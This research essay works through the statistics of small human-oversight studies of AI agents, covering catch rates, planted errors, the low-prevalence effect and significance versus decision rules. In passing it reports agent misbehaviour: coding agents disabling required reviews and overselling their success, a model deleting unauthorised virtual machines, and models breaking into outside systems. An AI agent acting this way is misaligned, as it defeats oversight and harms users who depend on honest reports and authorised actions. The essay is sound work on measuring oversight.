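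Selecting more uniform tasks carries a similar risk. Lee found that a curated benchmark with fixed prompts had about 1.5 times less variation between prompts than Chatbot Arena, where users write their own, but its coverage was narrower. The median margin between models was no larger on the curated benchmark (28.5 points, against 32.1), so lower variation did not make the typical difference between models easier to detect.

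Short tasks work best for choosing which method to test on long episodes, because a wrong choice at that stage wastes money but does not produce a false conclusion. They can still lead to the wrong choice, since a tool for navigating a long record may show no benefit on a short one.

### The best case for 50 episodes

Pairing and scoring are the two remedies that combine well. In the best design for 50 episodes, one person reviews each episode with help and another without, and both give a probability that the work is correct. The 100 reviews cost $60,000. This design can detect a gain of about 11 points if the two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and about 13 points if it is 0.25. Early stopping lowers the 11-point figure by less than a point, and adjusting for difficulty adds almost nothing.

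Detecting a 10-point gain would still take about 66 episodes, or $79,000 in reviews, compared with $312,000 for verdicts on separate episodes. Extra judges per episode would cost more than extra episodes wherever episodes are available. Planting errors in episodes would supply more faulty work to judge but would not reduce the number of judgments needed.

The 11-point figure depends most on the assumption that judges' probabilities follow correctness closely, and the evidence from finished agent episodes gives reason to doubt it. If the probabilities carry no more information than verdicts, the smallest gain that the same 50 paired episodes can detect is 16 to 19 points.

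## Can a small study measure whether judges catch rare failures?

A small study can measure whether judges catch rare failures only if the researchers supply the failures themselves. Serious misbehaviour is so rare in ordinary agent work that 50 episodes may contain none. Researchers can make half the episodes faulty, but people may catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rare.

### Catch rate and false alarms

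Accepting a faulty episode lowers a judge's catch rate. Rejecting a correct one raises the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct episodes that the judge marks as faulty. Overall accuracy mixes the two according to how common faulty episodes are:

accuracy = f × catch rate + (1 − f) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Here f is the share of episodes that are faulty. The table applies the formula to 1,000 episodes, of which 50 (5%) are faulty.

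| Judge | Faulty episodes caught, of 50 | Correct episodes rejected, of 950 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Catches 80%, with 10% false alarms | 40 | 95 | 89.5% |
| Catches 80%, with 2% false alarms | 40 | 19 | 97.1% |

When 5% of episodes are faulty, a judge who approves everything is 95% accurate but useless for safety, because they catch no failures. A second judge stops 40 faulty episodes but is less accurate, because their false alarms on correct episodes outnumber their catches.

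Accuracy also barely rises when the catch rate improves. If 5% of episodes are faulty, a method that raises the catch rate from 50% to 100% without adding false alarms raises accuracy by 2.5 points. If 2% are faulty, it raises accuracy by one point. Both gains are far too small to detect with tens of episodes per condition.

### How rare are serious failures in real agent work?

The rates in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research lab Transluce, come from 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from the lab's own work. Transluce looked for "monitor evasion", where the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by switching off a required review, and "overselling", where the agent claims more success than the record supports. It called a case severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences,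 such as unreviewed code reaching a live system.

OpenAI measured something similar before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, by having the model redo its employees' real coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in 0.25% of tasks, or about one in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one example from OpenAI's report, a user had authorised deleting three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others and ran a destructive cleanup on those.

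For each of these rates, the table gives the chance that 50 randomly chosen episodes would include no such case and the number of episodes that would contain ten cases on average.

| Behaviour | Rate | Chance of none in 50 | Episodes for ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling of any severity, public sessions | 34.7% | almost zero | 29 |
| Monitor evasion of any severity, public sessions | 14.7% | under 0.1% | 68 |
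| Severe monitor evasion, public sessions | 1.9% | 38% | 526 |
| Severe overselling, public sessions | 1.8% | 40% | 556 |
| Strongly objectionable actions, OpenAI employees' tasks | 0.25% | 88% | about 4,000 |
| Severe overselling, Transluce's own sessions | 0.1% | 95% | about 10,000 |

Ordinary exaggeration occurs in about a third of the public sessions, so a small study can measure whether judges notice it. Severe cases are harder to study this way because they are rare.

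These rates are rough. A language model rated Transluce's sessions, and a second model challenged every severe rating, which reduces false positives but may remove some real cases. Transluce also found it hard to detect lies by omission, such as an agent saying work was ready without mentioning that it had skipped a review. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion. If failures cluster like this, a random sample is even more likely to contain no failures. OpenAI cautions that its internal traffic differs from outside use.

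The most serious failures on record are much rarer still. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases like those in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and found four incidents involving seven runs. All seven were in cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, so they don't give a rate for ordinary work. If an experiment with human judges sampled transcripts at random, it would almost certainly include no such events.

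### What 50 ordinary episodes can show

Suppose that 2% of episodes are faulty and a study draws 50 at random for each condition. The chance that one condition has no faulty episode is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The chance that at least one of the two conditions has none is 60%, and in that case the study cannot compare catch rates. Each condition has one faulty episode on average, and a condition with exactly one can only have a catch rate of 0% or 100%.

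A result of zero misses is also weak evidence. If no faulty episode gets past the judge in 50 reviews, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of accepted failures is 5.8%, found by solving (1 − r)⁵⁰ = 5% for r. The rule of three, a common shortcut that divides 3 by the number of reviews, gives 6%. Since only 2% of the episodes are faulty in this example, the result doesn't even rule out a judge who accepts everything, because such a judge would have zero misses in 36% of studies.

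In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind by comparing how likely it would be under two possible failure rates. (Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses.) If accepted failures occurred in 2% of episodes, 50 clean reviews would be 0.60 times as likely as if they occurred in 1%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should then put the chance of the lower one at 62%. Changing the odds tenfold would take about 227 clean reviews.

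If every episode is faulty, each one tests whether the judge catches failures, so a perfect score is stronger evidence. A judge who catches 50 out of 50 faulty episodes probably has a true catch rate of at least 94%. A judge who catches 10 out of 10 probably has a true catch rate of at least 74%.

### Comparing two catch rates

Only faulty episodes contribute to a comparison of catch rates, and with 10 per condition, a study can miss even a very large improvement. Suppose the true catch rate is 50% for unaided judges and 100% for assisted judges. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 if the unaided judges catch five of their 10 faulty episodes, and 0.09 if they catch six. They catch five or fewer in 62% of studies, so the power at the 0.05 level is 62%. If assistance instead raises the true catch rate from 50% to 80%, the power is only 13%.

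The next table shows how many episodes a study needs to detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 75%, which halves the misses. The two-proportion formula gives 58 faulty episodes per condition. The costs again assume four-hour reviews at $150 an hour.

| Share of episodes that are faulty | Episodes per condition | Cost of the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 | $139,000 |
| 20% | 290 | $348,000 |
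| 5% | 1,160 | $1.4 million |
| 2% | 2,900 | $3.5 million |
| 0.25% | 23,200 | $28 million |

Kaur's calculation for red-team tests gives similarly large sample sizes. An evaluator needs about 4,670 prompts per model to confirm, with 80% power and a two-sided test, that a model's harm rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%. The largest of the eight published test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and the suites' power to detect this improvement ranges from 15% to 59%. The harm rates are assumptions, but Kaur's conclusion that the suites are too small for rare harms holds over a wide range of rates.

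The same arithmetic applies to human oversight. If 2% of episodes are faulty and judges miss half of those, 1% of all episodes are accepted failures. A method that halves the misses reduces that share to 0.5%. A researcher who counted only accepted failures would need Kaur's 4,670 episodes per condition, at a cost of $5.6 million. Knowing which episodes were faulty reduces the number to the 2,900 in the table, because the comparison is no longer affected by chance differences in how many faulty episodes each condition received.

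Large developers face the same shortage of cases when they test automatic monitors. In one of OpenAI's tests of whether a monitor could detect an agent's false promises to keep working in the background, each result for GPT-5.6 Sol was based on only two to five positive cases. OpenAI called the apparent decline in the monitor's performance highly uncertain.

### Planting known errors

Researchers can avoid a shortage of failures by planting errors. They take an episode in which the agent succeeded, insert a fault, such as a changed figure or a skipped test, and record where it is. If half of 50 episodes are faulty, each condition has 25 episodes for measuring the catch rate and 25 for measuring false alarms.

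Even this design detects only large changes. With 25 faulty episodes per condition and a starting catch rate of 50%, the minimum detectable gain is 36 points. The Microsoft study of computer-use agents had 24 judgments of faulty episodes per condition and a catch rate of 54%, so it could reliably detect only a rise to about 90%.

The study must also report false alarms, because a method can raise the catch rate just by making judges more suspicious. If half of the episodes are faulty, a judge who rejects half of the episodes at random catches about half of the faults. Asking judges to say what is wrong helps, since researchers know where the planted fault is and can tell a real catch from a lucky rejection. But the false-alarm rate is no easier to measure than the catch rate. Even in the larger design with 116 episodes per condition, a method that doubled false alarms from 10% to 20% would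 produce a significant difference only about a third of the time.

Planted errors also let researchers check that their procedure can detect a problem. Kaur asks red teams to test their methods on a model known to have the dangerous capability, because otherwise a clean result could mean either that the new model is safe or that the method is weak. Similarly, a judge's approval of 50 episodes shows little unless the researchers know that the judge would have rejected a faulty one.

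Researchers can use the detection and false-alarm rates to estimate what would happen at a realistic failure rate. Suppose a judge in the planted study catches 75% of faults and rejects 10% of correct episodes. In 1,000 ordinary episodes with 20 faults, that judge would miss five faults and reject 98 correct episodes. Only 15 of the 113 rejections, or 13%, would be justified. This estimate assumes that both rates stay the same when faults are rare.

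### Planted errors may be easier to catch

A planted failure may be more obvious than a real one. METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of agent episodes with concerning behaviour, some natural and some prompted by the researchers. METR warned that the prompted examples are often obvious and may lack realism, and that agents may sometimes be able to misbehave more subtly. It therefore considers good performance on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

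Obvious faults also make it harder to compare methods, because if unaided judges already catch 90% of them, there is too little room for a detectable gain. Editing the record can instead exaggerate a method's benefit. A changed figure may contradict later steps, which would make a tool that looks for contradictions seem more useful than it is against real failures.

Researchers could instead collect real failures and show judges a sample in which half of the episodes are failures. Transluce's public sessions contain roughly 90 severe cases of each behaviour, enough for a study of this size. However, a model judge found those cases, so the sample would leave out the failures the model missed, which may be the ones where human judges are needed most.

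### People miss more when failures are rare

Visual search researchers have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. This matters for work such as breast cancer screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that doctors in North America find three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. Laboratory search tasks, like an oversight study with planted errors, usually contain a target half of the time.

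In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. Experience doesn't remove this effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and airport screeners among the people who show it.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The miss rate depends on sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from a harmless item, and on the criterion, which is how much evidence the person demands before reporting a target. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted strongly towards answering "absent" (g = −1.80), while sensitivity did not reliably change (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). In some studies, miss rates rose from 10%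 to between 30% and 40%.

Suppose that in an oversight study, half of the episodes are faulty, and a judge catches 90% of faults with 10% false alarms. Now suppose that only 2% of episodes are faulty, and this rarity lowers the catch rate to 65%. If the judge's ability stays the same, the standard model of such decisions predicts that false alarms fall to about 1.5%. The judge would then miss 35% of faults instead of 10%, but overall accuracy would rise from 90% to about 98%.

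The effect may be smaller in oversight than in the laboratory, or may reverse. Caruso and colleagues found it was stronger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Supervisors of AI agents often get no such feedback, because a fault they accept may never be discovered. When people sort items into categories without feedback, they can broaden the rare categories and so report more cases instead of fewer. Deciding whether an agent's work is acceptable resembles those tasks at least as much as it resembles searching a bag for a weapon. The smaller studies in the meta-analysis also reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

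A study with planted errors is better for testing whether a method helps judges tell faulty work from correct work than for predicting how many failures they will miss in practice. Evidence that people's ability to make this distinction changes little as errors become rarer supports the first use, although it comes from searching images rather than reading long records.

Judges' expectations also affect how hard they search. A judge who reviews ten long episodes sees too few to learn the failure rate, so their expectation will depend mostly on what the researchers tell them. A judge who is told that half of the episodes are faulty will probably search harder than a supervisor who has approved the last hundred episodes.

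Planted errors could also keep real supervisors alert, but the evidence from screening is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only one, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

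## What does a small study show when it finds a difference, or none?

A statistically significant gain in a study with 30 episodes per condition is almost certainly an overestimate. A non-significant result is usually consistent with anything from a serious loss to a gain larger than debate's. Such a study can still be a sensible basis for choosing between two methods if the choice is easy to reverse. As before, the calculations assume judges who are right 74% of the time without help, independent judgments, and four-hour reviews at $150 an hour.

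### A significant gain is usually too large

Suppose assistance truly raises accuracy from 74% to 84%. With 30 episodes per condition, a study has about a 15% chance of finding a significant gain. At these accuracies, the observed gap must be about 20 points to be significant, for example 28 correct judgments against 22. Gaps of 17 points or less can be significant only when one group of judges is nearly perfect. Nearly every significant gain is therefore at least twice the true gain of 10 points.

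The average significant result in this example is a gain of 26 points. A gain that large occurs when the comparison judges have bad luck and the assisted judges have good luck in the same experiment, with perhaps 19 right answers against 27. The experiment itself is not biased, because the observed gains would average the true 10 points over many repetitions. Readers overestimate the gain when journals or researchers leave out the repetitions that did not reach significance.

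In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) describe two ways a significant result can mislead. A Type M (magnitude) error is an overestimate of the effect's size. They measure it by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. Both depend on the size of the true effect relative to the standard error. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 and sign errors almost never happen. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and sign errors when it falls below about 10%.

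The table applies their method to oversight experiments.

| True gain | Episodes per condition | Chance of a significant gain | Average size of a significant result | Significant results that point the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 30 | 15% | 26 points | 1% |
| 10 points | 50 | 23% | 21 points | 0.3% |
| 10 points | 100 | 41% | 15 points | under 0.1% |
| 5 points | 30 | 7% | 26 points | 10% |
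| 5 points | 50 | 8% | 20 points | 6% |
| 5 points | 100 | 13% | 15 points | 2% |

With 30 episodes per condition, a significant result averages 26 points whether the true gain is 10 points, 5 points or zero. In studies this small, the size of a significant result depends on the number of episodes, so readers can learn almost nothing about the method from it.

If the true gain is 5 points, about one in ten significant results will show a loss. A laboratory could then abandon a helpful method because it found a loss with a p-value below 0.05.

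Even a large sample can produce these errors if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin examined a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research on births suggested that any real difference was well under 1 point. If the real difference were 0.3 points, a significant result from that survey would overstate it 25-fold on average and have the wrong sign about 40% of the time.

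Debate experiments with human judges provide stronger evidence. When Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy using human experts, only a gap of nearly 10 points or more could reach significance, so their 10-point result is about the smallest they could have reported as significant. If the true gain were 5 points, significant results from that design would average about 14. Rahman and colleagues found a similar gap in a much larger sample, which makes such a large overestimate less likely, at least for comparisons with consultancy.

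Exaggerated results also lead researchers to make the next study too small. A researcher who took a 25-point pilot result at face value would calculate that 29 episodes per condition were enough to confirm it. If the true gain were 10 points, the second study would again have about a 15% chance of finding it, and a failure to find it would seem to contradict the pilot. Gelman and Carlin recommend basing the assumed effect on evidence from outside the study and trying a range of values, because published estimates have often been inflated by the same selection for significance.

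### Objections to these two measures

The exaggeration ratio requires a guess about the true gain, and that guess largely determines the answer. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, prefers to teach the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed difference that would be significant and requires no assumption about the true gain. In the example above, it is about 20 points. Debate gains about 10 points over consultancy, so if the true gain were that size, any significant gain the experiment found would be at least about twice as large as the true one.

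Lakens also calls the concept of sign errors incoherent. The calculation rules out an effect of exactly zero, and he argues that this leaves only the ordinary false-alarm rate of a test for direction. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, an article by Lakens and colleagues, recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero and adjusting published estimates for selection. In an oversight experiment, testing whether the gain exceeds 3 points would increase the gap the study must observe by 3 points.

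Gelman replied on the same page that he and Carlin wanted to explain what happens when people select results by significance. He rarely uses the measures in his own research because he rarely selects that way. He still recommends analyzing the design before any study, and tells students to simulate data before collecting any.

The disagreement makes little difference to a study of 30 episodes, because the critical effect size and the exaggeration ratio both show that a significant estimated gain will be far too large. The critical effect size is easier to defend in a published report because nobody can dispute its assumptions about the method. But it does not show how often a significant result would point the wrong way, which matters when the plausible gain is 5 points or less.

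### What a result without significance leaves open

The final Microsoft study, with 48 judgments per condition, found a gain of 4.2 points. If the judgments were independent, the standard error is 8.8 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 21. The result is therefore consistent with an interface that seriously misleads its users and with one whose benefit is twice debate's advantage over consultancy.

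Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarised this result as "no meaningful effect on accuracy" because their estimate of 0.18 fell just below 0.2, the usual cut-off for a small standardised effect. That cut-off doesn't account for uncertainty, and their published interval runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit on the same scale. "Accuracy rose by 4 points, with an interval from −13 to +21" would be a more accurate summary.

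A null result can be informative if its confidence interval is narrow. The much larger Recchia experiment with research questions ruled out even a 5-point gain in accuracy from the kind of help it tested. Both studies reported no significant gain, but only the Recchia experiment gives a reason to stop working on its method.

The same holds for preference tests between AI models. Lee points out that a public leaderboard that typically collects no more than 500 judgments per pair of models can easily miss a real 56% preference for one model.

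### Why observed power adds nothing

Researchers who find no significant difference sometimes calculate their study's observed power, which is its power to detect a difference as large as the one they observed. If it is low, they conclude that the study was too small to count against the method. If it is high, they conclude that there is probably no effect.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this calculation cannot help, because the p-value already determines its answer. For a test based on a bell curve with a two-sided 5% level, the relation is:

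observed power = Φ(|z| − 1.96) + Φ(−|z| − 1.96)

Here z is the observed difference divided by its standard error, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, a p-value of 0.20 gives 25%, and a p-value of 0.64, the value from the Microsoft counts, gives 8%. A nonsignificant result can't have high observed power in this test. Observed power is just the p-value converted to another scale, so it isn't an independent check on the study.

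The usual interpretation also leads to a contradiction, which Hoenig and Heisey call the power approach paradox. Suppose two experiments each observe a gain of 4.2 points, one with 48 judgments per condition (p = 0.64) and the other with 400 (p = 0.17). Observed power is 8% in the first and 28% in the second. By the usual interpretation, the second experiment is stronger evidence that the method has no effect, although its data fit a zero effect less well. Confidence intervals avoid this contradiction. The second experiment's interval runs from about −2 to +10 points, so it excludes large gains but still allows a useful one.

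Hoenig and Heisey's criticism also applies to using the minimum detectable effect to interpret finished results. A nonsignificant result does not rule out a gain just because the study would probably have detected it. Suppose the standard error is 7 points and the observed gain is 13.7 points, just short of significance. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a gain of 27.4 points, but the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 27.4, so the data do not exclude a gain that large. The minimum detectable effect helps researchers choose a design, but once the data are in, they need the interval to see which gains remain possible.

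Some power calculations made after data collection may still be useful. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that observed power for a single test is seldom informative, but objects to people citing Hoenig and Heisey's paper against other uses of observed effects. A later post on the site, *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026), questions why researchers approve of calculating power before a study but distrust calculating it afterwards.

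In a power calculation, the source of the assumed effect matters more than when the calculation is done. The design used by Michael and colleagues had a 49% chance of finding a 10-point gain. If the 10 points come only from that study, this figure nearly restates its p-value of 0.04. If they come from the other debate experiments, it describes the design's ability to detect a gain of that size. Estimating how many judgments a new study would need is also legitimate, because the estimate is used to plan a future experiment rather than to explain a past one.

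### Showing that two methods are equally good

Researchers sometimes want to show that two methods do not differ, for instance that a cheap review tool is as good as an expensive one. Failing to find a difference cannot show this. Hoenig and Heisey describe equivalence testing, which reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The starting assumption is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the researcher can claim equivalence only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

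The standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against a loss as large as the margin and one against a gain as large as the margin. Both must be significant at 5%. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. If the two methods are truly equal, the number of episodes per condition needed for 80% power is approximately:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

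The value 1.645 is the cutoff for a one-sided 5% test. The value 1.282 allows each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing, so both succeed 80% of the time.

With p at 74% and a margin of 5 points, the study needs about 1,300 episodes per condition, and the reviews cost $1.6 million. With a 10-point margin, it needs 330 episodes per condition, and the reviews cost $396,000. But a 10-point margin would be too loose for most purposes, because two methods could pass as equivalent even if they differed by almost as much as debate's published advantage over consultancy.

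With 50 episodes per condition, a study can reliably show that two methods are equivalent only to within 26 points. If the baseline is 74% accurate, the study could show only that the new method's accuracy is above 48% and below 100%. The Microsoft result has a 90% interval from about −10 to +19 points, so it supports equivalence only for readers who consider a 19-point difference negligible.

If a tool makes reviews faster, a safety team may only need evidence that it does not make them much less accurate, without ruling out a gain in accuracy. Excluding a loss of 5 points takes a single one-sided test and about 950 episodes per condition. With 50 episodes per condition, a study can reliably exclude only losses of about 22 points or more. Hoenig and Heisey name product safety and environmental damage as areas where people want the burden of proof reversed in this way, because missing a harm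 is the more serious error there. Tools that help people check AI work probably belong on that list.

### The case against 5% and 80%

These sample sizes follow from the convention of 5% significance and 80% power. Arslan and Zenker (2024) criticise Cohen's 80% figure for making it normal to accept a 20% chance of a miss but only a 5% chance of a false alarm. They argue that limited resources, Cohen's reason for the figure, explain the convention but don't justify it. They also argue that the convention suits an individual researcher better than a whole field, whose published estimates then often fail to replicate.

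Setting the two error rates equal can make a study larger or smaller, depending on the rate. To detect a gain from 74% to 84%, a study needs 260 episodes per condition under the convention, about 430 with both error rates at 5%, and about 150 with both at 20%. The choice depends on how bad each error is, which is not a statistical question.

Manski and Tetenov (2016) make a more radical objection in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*. They argue that medical trials exist to help people choose treatments, and that power is "at most loosely connected to effective treatment choice". Under the usual rule, doctors keep the old treatment unless the new one is significantly better. This guards more strictly against switching to a worse treatment than against keeping one, although a patient who gets the worse treatment loses the same amount in either case.

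Their alternative starts from regret, the average benefit a decision rule loses by sometimes choosing the worse option. It equals the size of the true difference multiplied by the probability of a wrong choice. A trial is large enough if some rule keeps regret below a chosen limit, whatever the true difference is. They study the simplest rule, which is to choose the option that scored better in the sample, however small the lead.

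Applied to oversight, this rule chooses the better method much more often than a significance test does.

| Episodes per condition | Better method scores higher, true gain 10 points | Significant gain, true gain 10 points | Better method scores higher, true gain 5 points | Significant gain, true gain 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 83% | 15% | 68% | 7% |
| 50 | 89% | 23% | 72% | 8% |
| 100 | 96% | 41% | 80% | 13% |

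If a new method is truly 10 points more accurate than the old one, a laboratory that runs 30 episodes per condition and adopts the higher scorer will pick the worse method 17% of the time and lose 1.7 points of accuracy on average. A laboratory that switches only if the difference is statistically significant will keep the worse method 85% of the time and lose 8.5 points on average.

The rule also limits the worst case. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, a working-paper version of the argument, prove that regret is at most 0.43/√n with n subjects in each of two groups, for any outcome measured between 0 and 1. The average loss is therefore at most 8 points with 30 episodes per group, and at most 5 points with 74. This bound is cautious, since a direct calculation for right-or-wrong judgments puts the worst average loss at about 2 points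 with 30 episodes per group, compared with about 13 points for the rule that waits for significance.

### False claims and choices that are hard to reverse

Defenders of the significance test can answer that a research field does more than choose between two options. Suppose that one in ten proposed oversight methods truly adds 10 points and the rest add nothing. If researchers test each one with 30 episodes per condition, more than half of the methods will pass the higher-score rule, but only about 16% of those will work. If they then published every method that passed as an improvement, most of their claims would be false.

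The significance test does better in this example, but the 5% level protects a field well only when power is also high. With small samples, only about 41% of the methods that show a significant gain would work, and the test would miss the one good method 85% of the time. With 260 episodes per condition, about 78% of the significant gains would be real.

The defenders also point to the consequences of switching methods. A developer might train hundreds of reviewers in a new method, or rely on it to decide whether a model is safe to release. If the method actually lowers accuracy by 10 points, then with 30 episodes per condition, the higher-score rule would still select it 17% of the time, while the significance rule would select it about once in 600 trials.

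Supporters of the decision view can include such costs in the calculation. If switching is worth it only for a gain of at least 5 points, the laboratory can require an observed lead of more than 5 points, or a larger one still if harm is worse than a missed gain. Supporters can also point out that keeping the current practice has its own risks. If unaided judges miss half of the faulty episodes, as they nearly did in the Microsoft study, waiting for a p-value below 0.05 may leave a dangerous practice in place for years.

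This reply works only if the laboratory has measured the right benefit. Regret in accuracy weights a wrongly rejected episode the same as an accepted failure, while a safety team may consider the accepted failure a hundred times worse. A method can score higher overall and catch fewer faults, and a study with 15 faulty episodes per condition is unlikely to reveal this. Other laboratories also weigh these errors differently, so they need an estimate and an interval for their own decisions, not just the name of the winning method.

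The decision view is more convincing for choices within one laboratory between methods that cost about the same and that the staff can change next month. The 5% standard, or a stricter one, is more convincing for published claims that a method works and for commitments that would be hard to undo. A study with 30 episodes per condition can guide a laboratory's internal choice, as long as nobody later cites the winning method as an established improvement.

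A laboratory that acts on such a study should also keep using both methods for a while, because if it drops the losing method at once, it will never find out whether it chose wrongly. Another 30 episodes per condition would raise the chance of identifying the better method from 83% to 91% if its true advantage is 10 points, and from 68% to 74% if it is 5 points.
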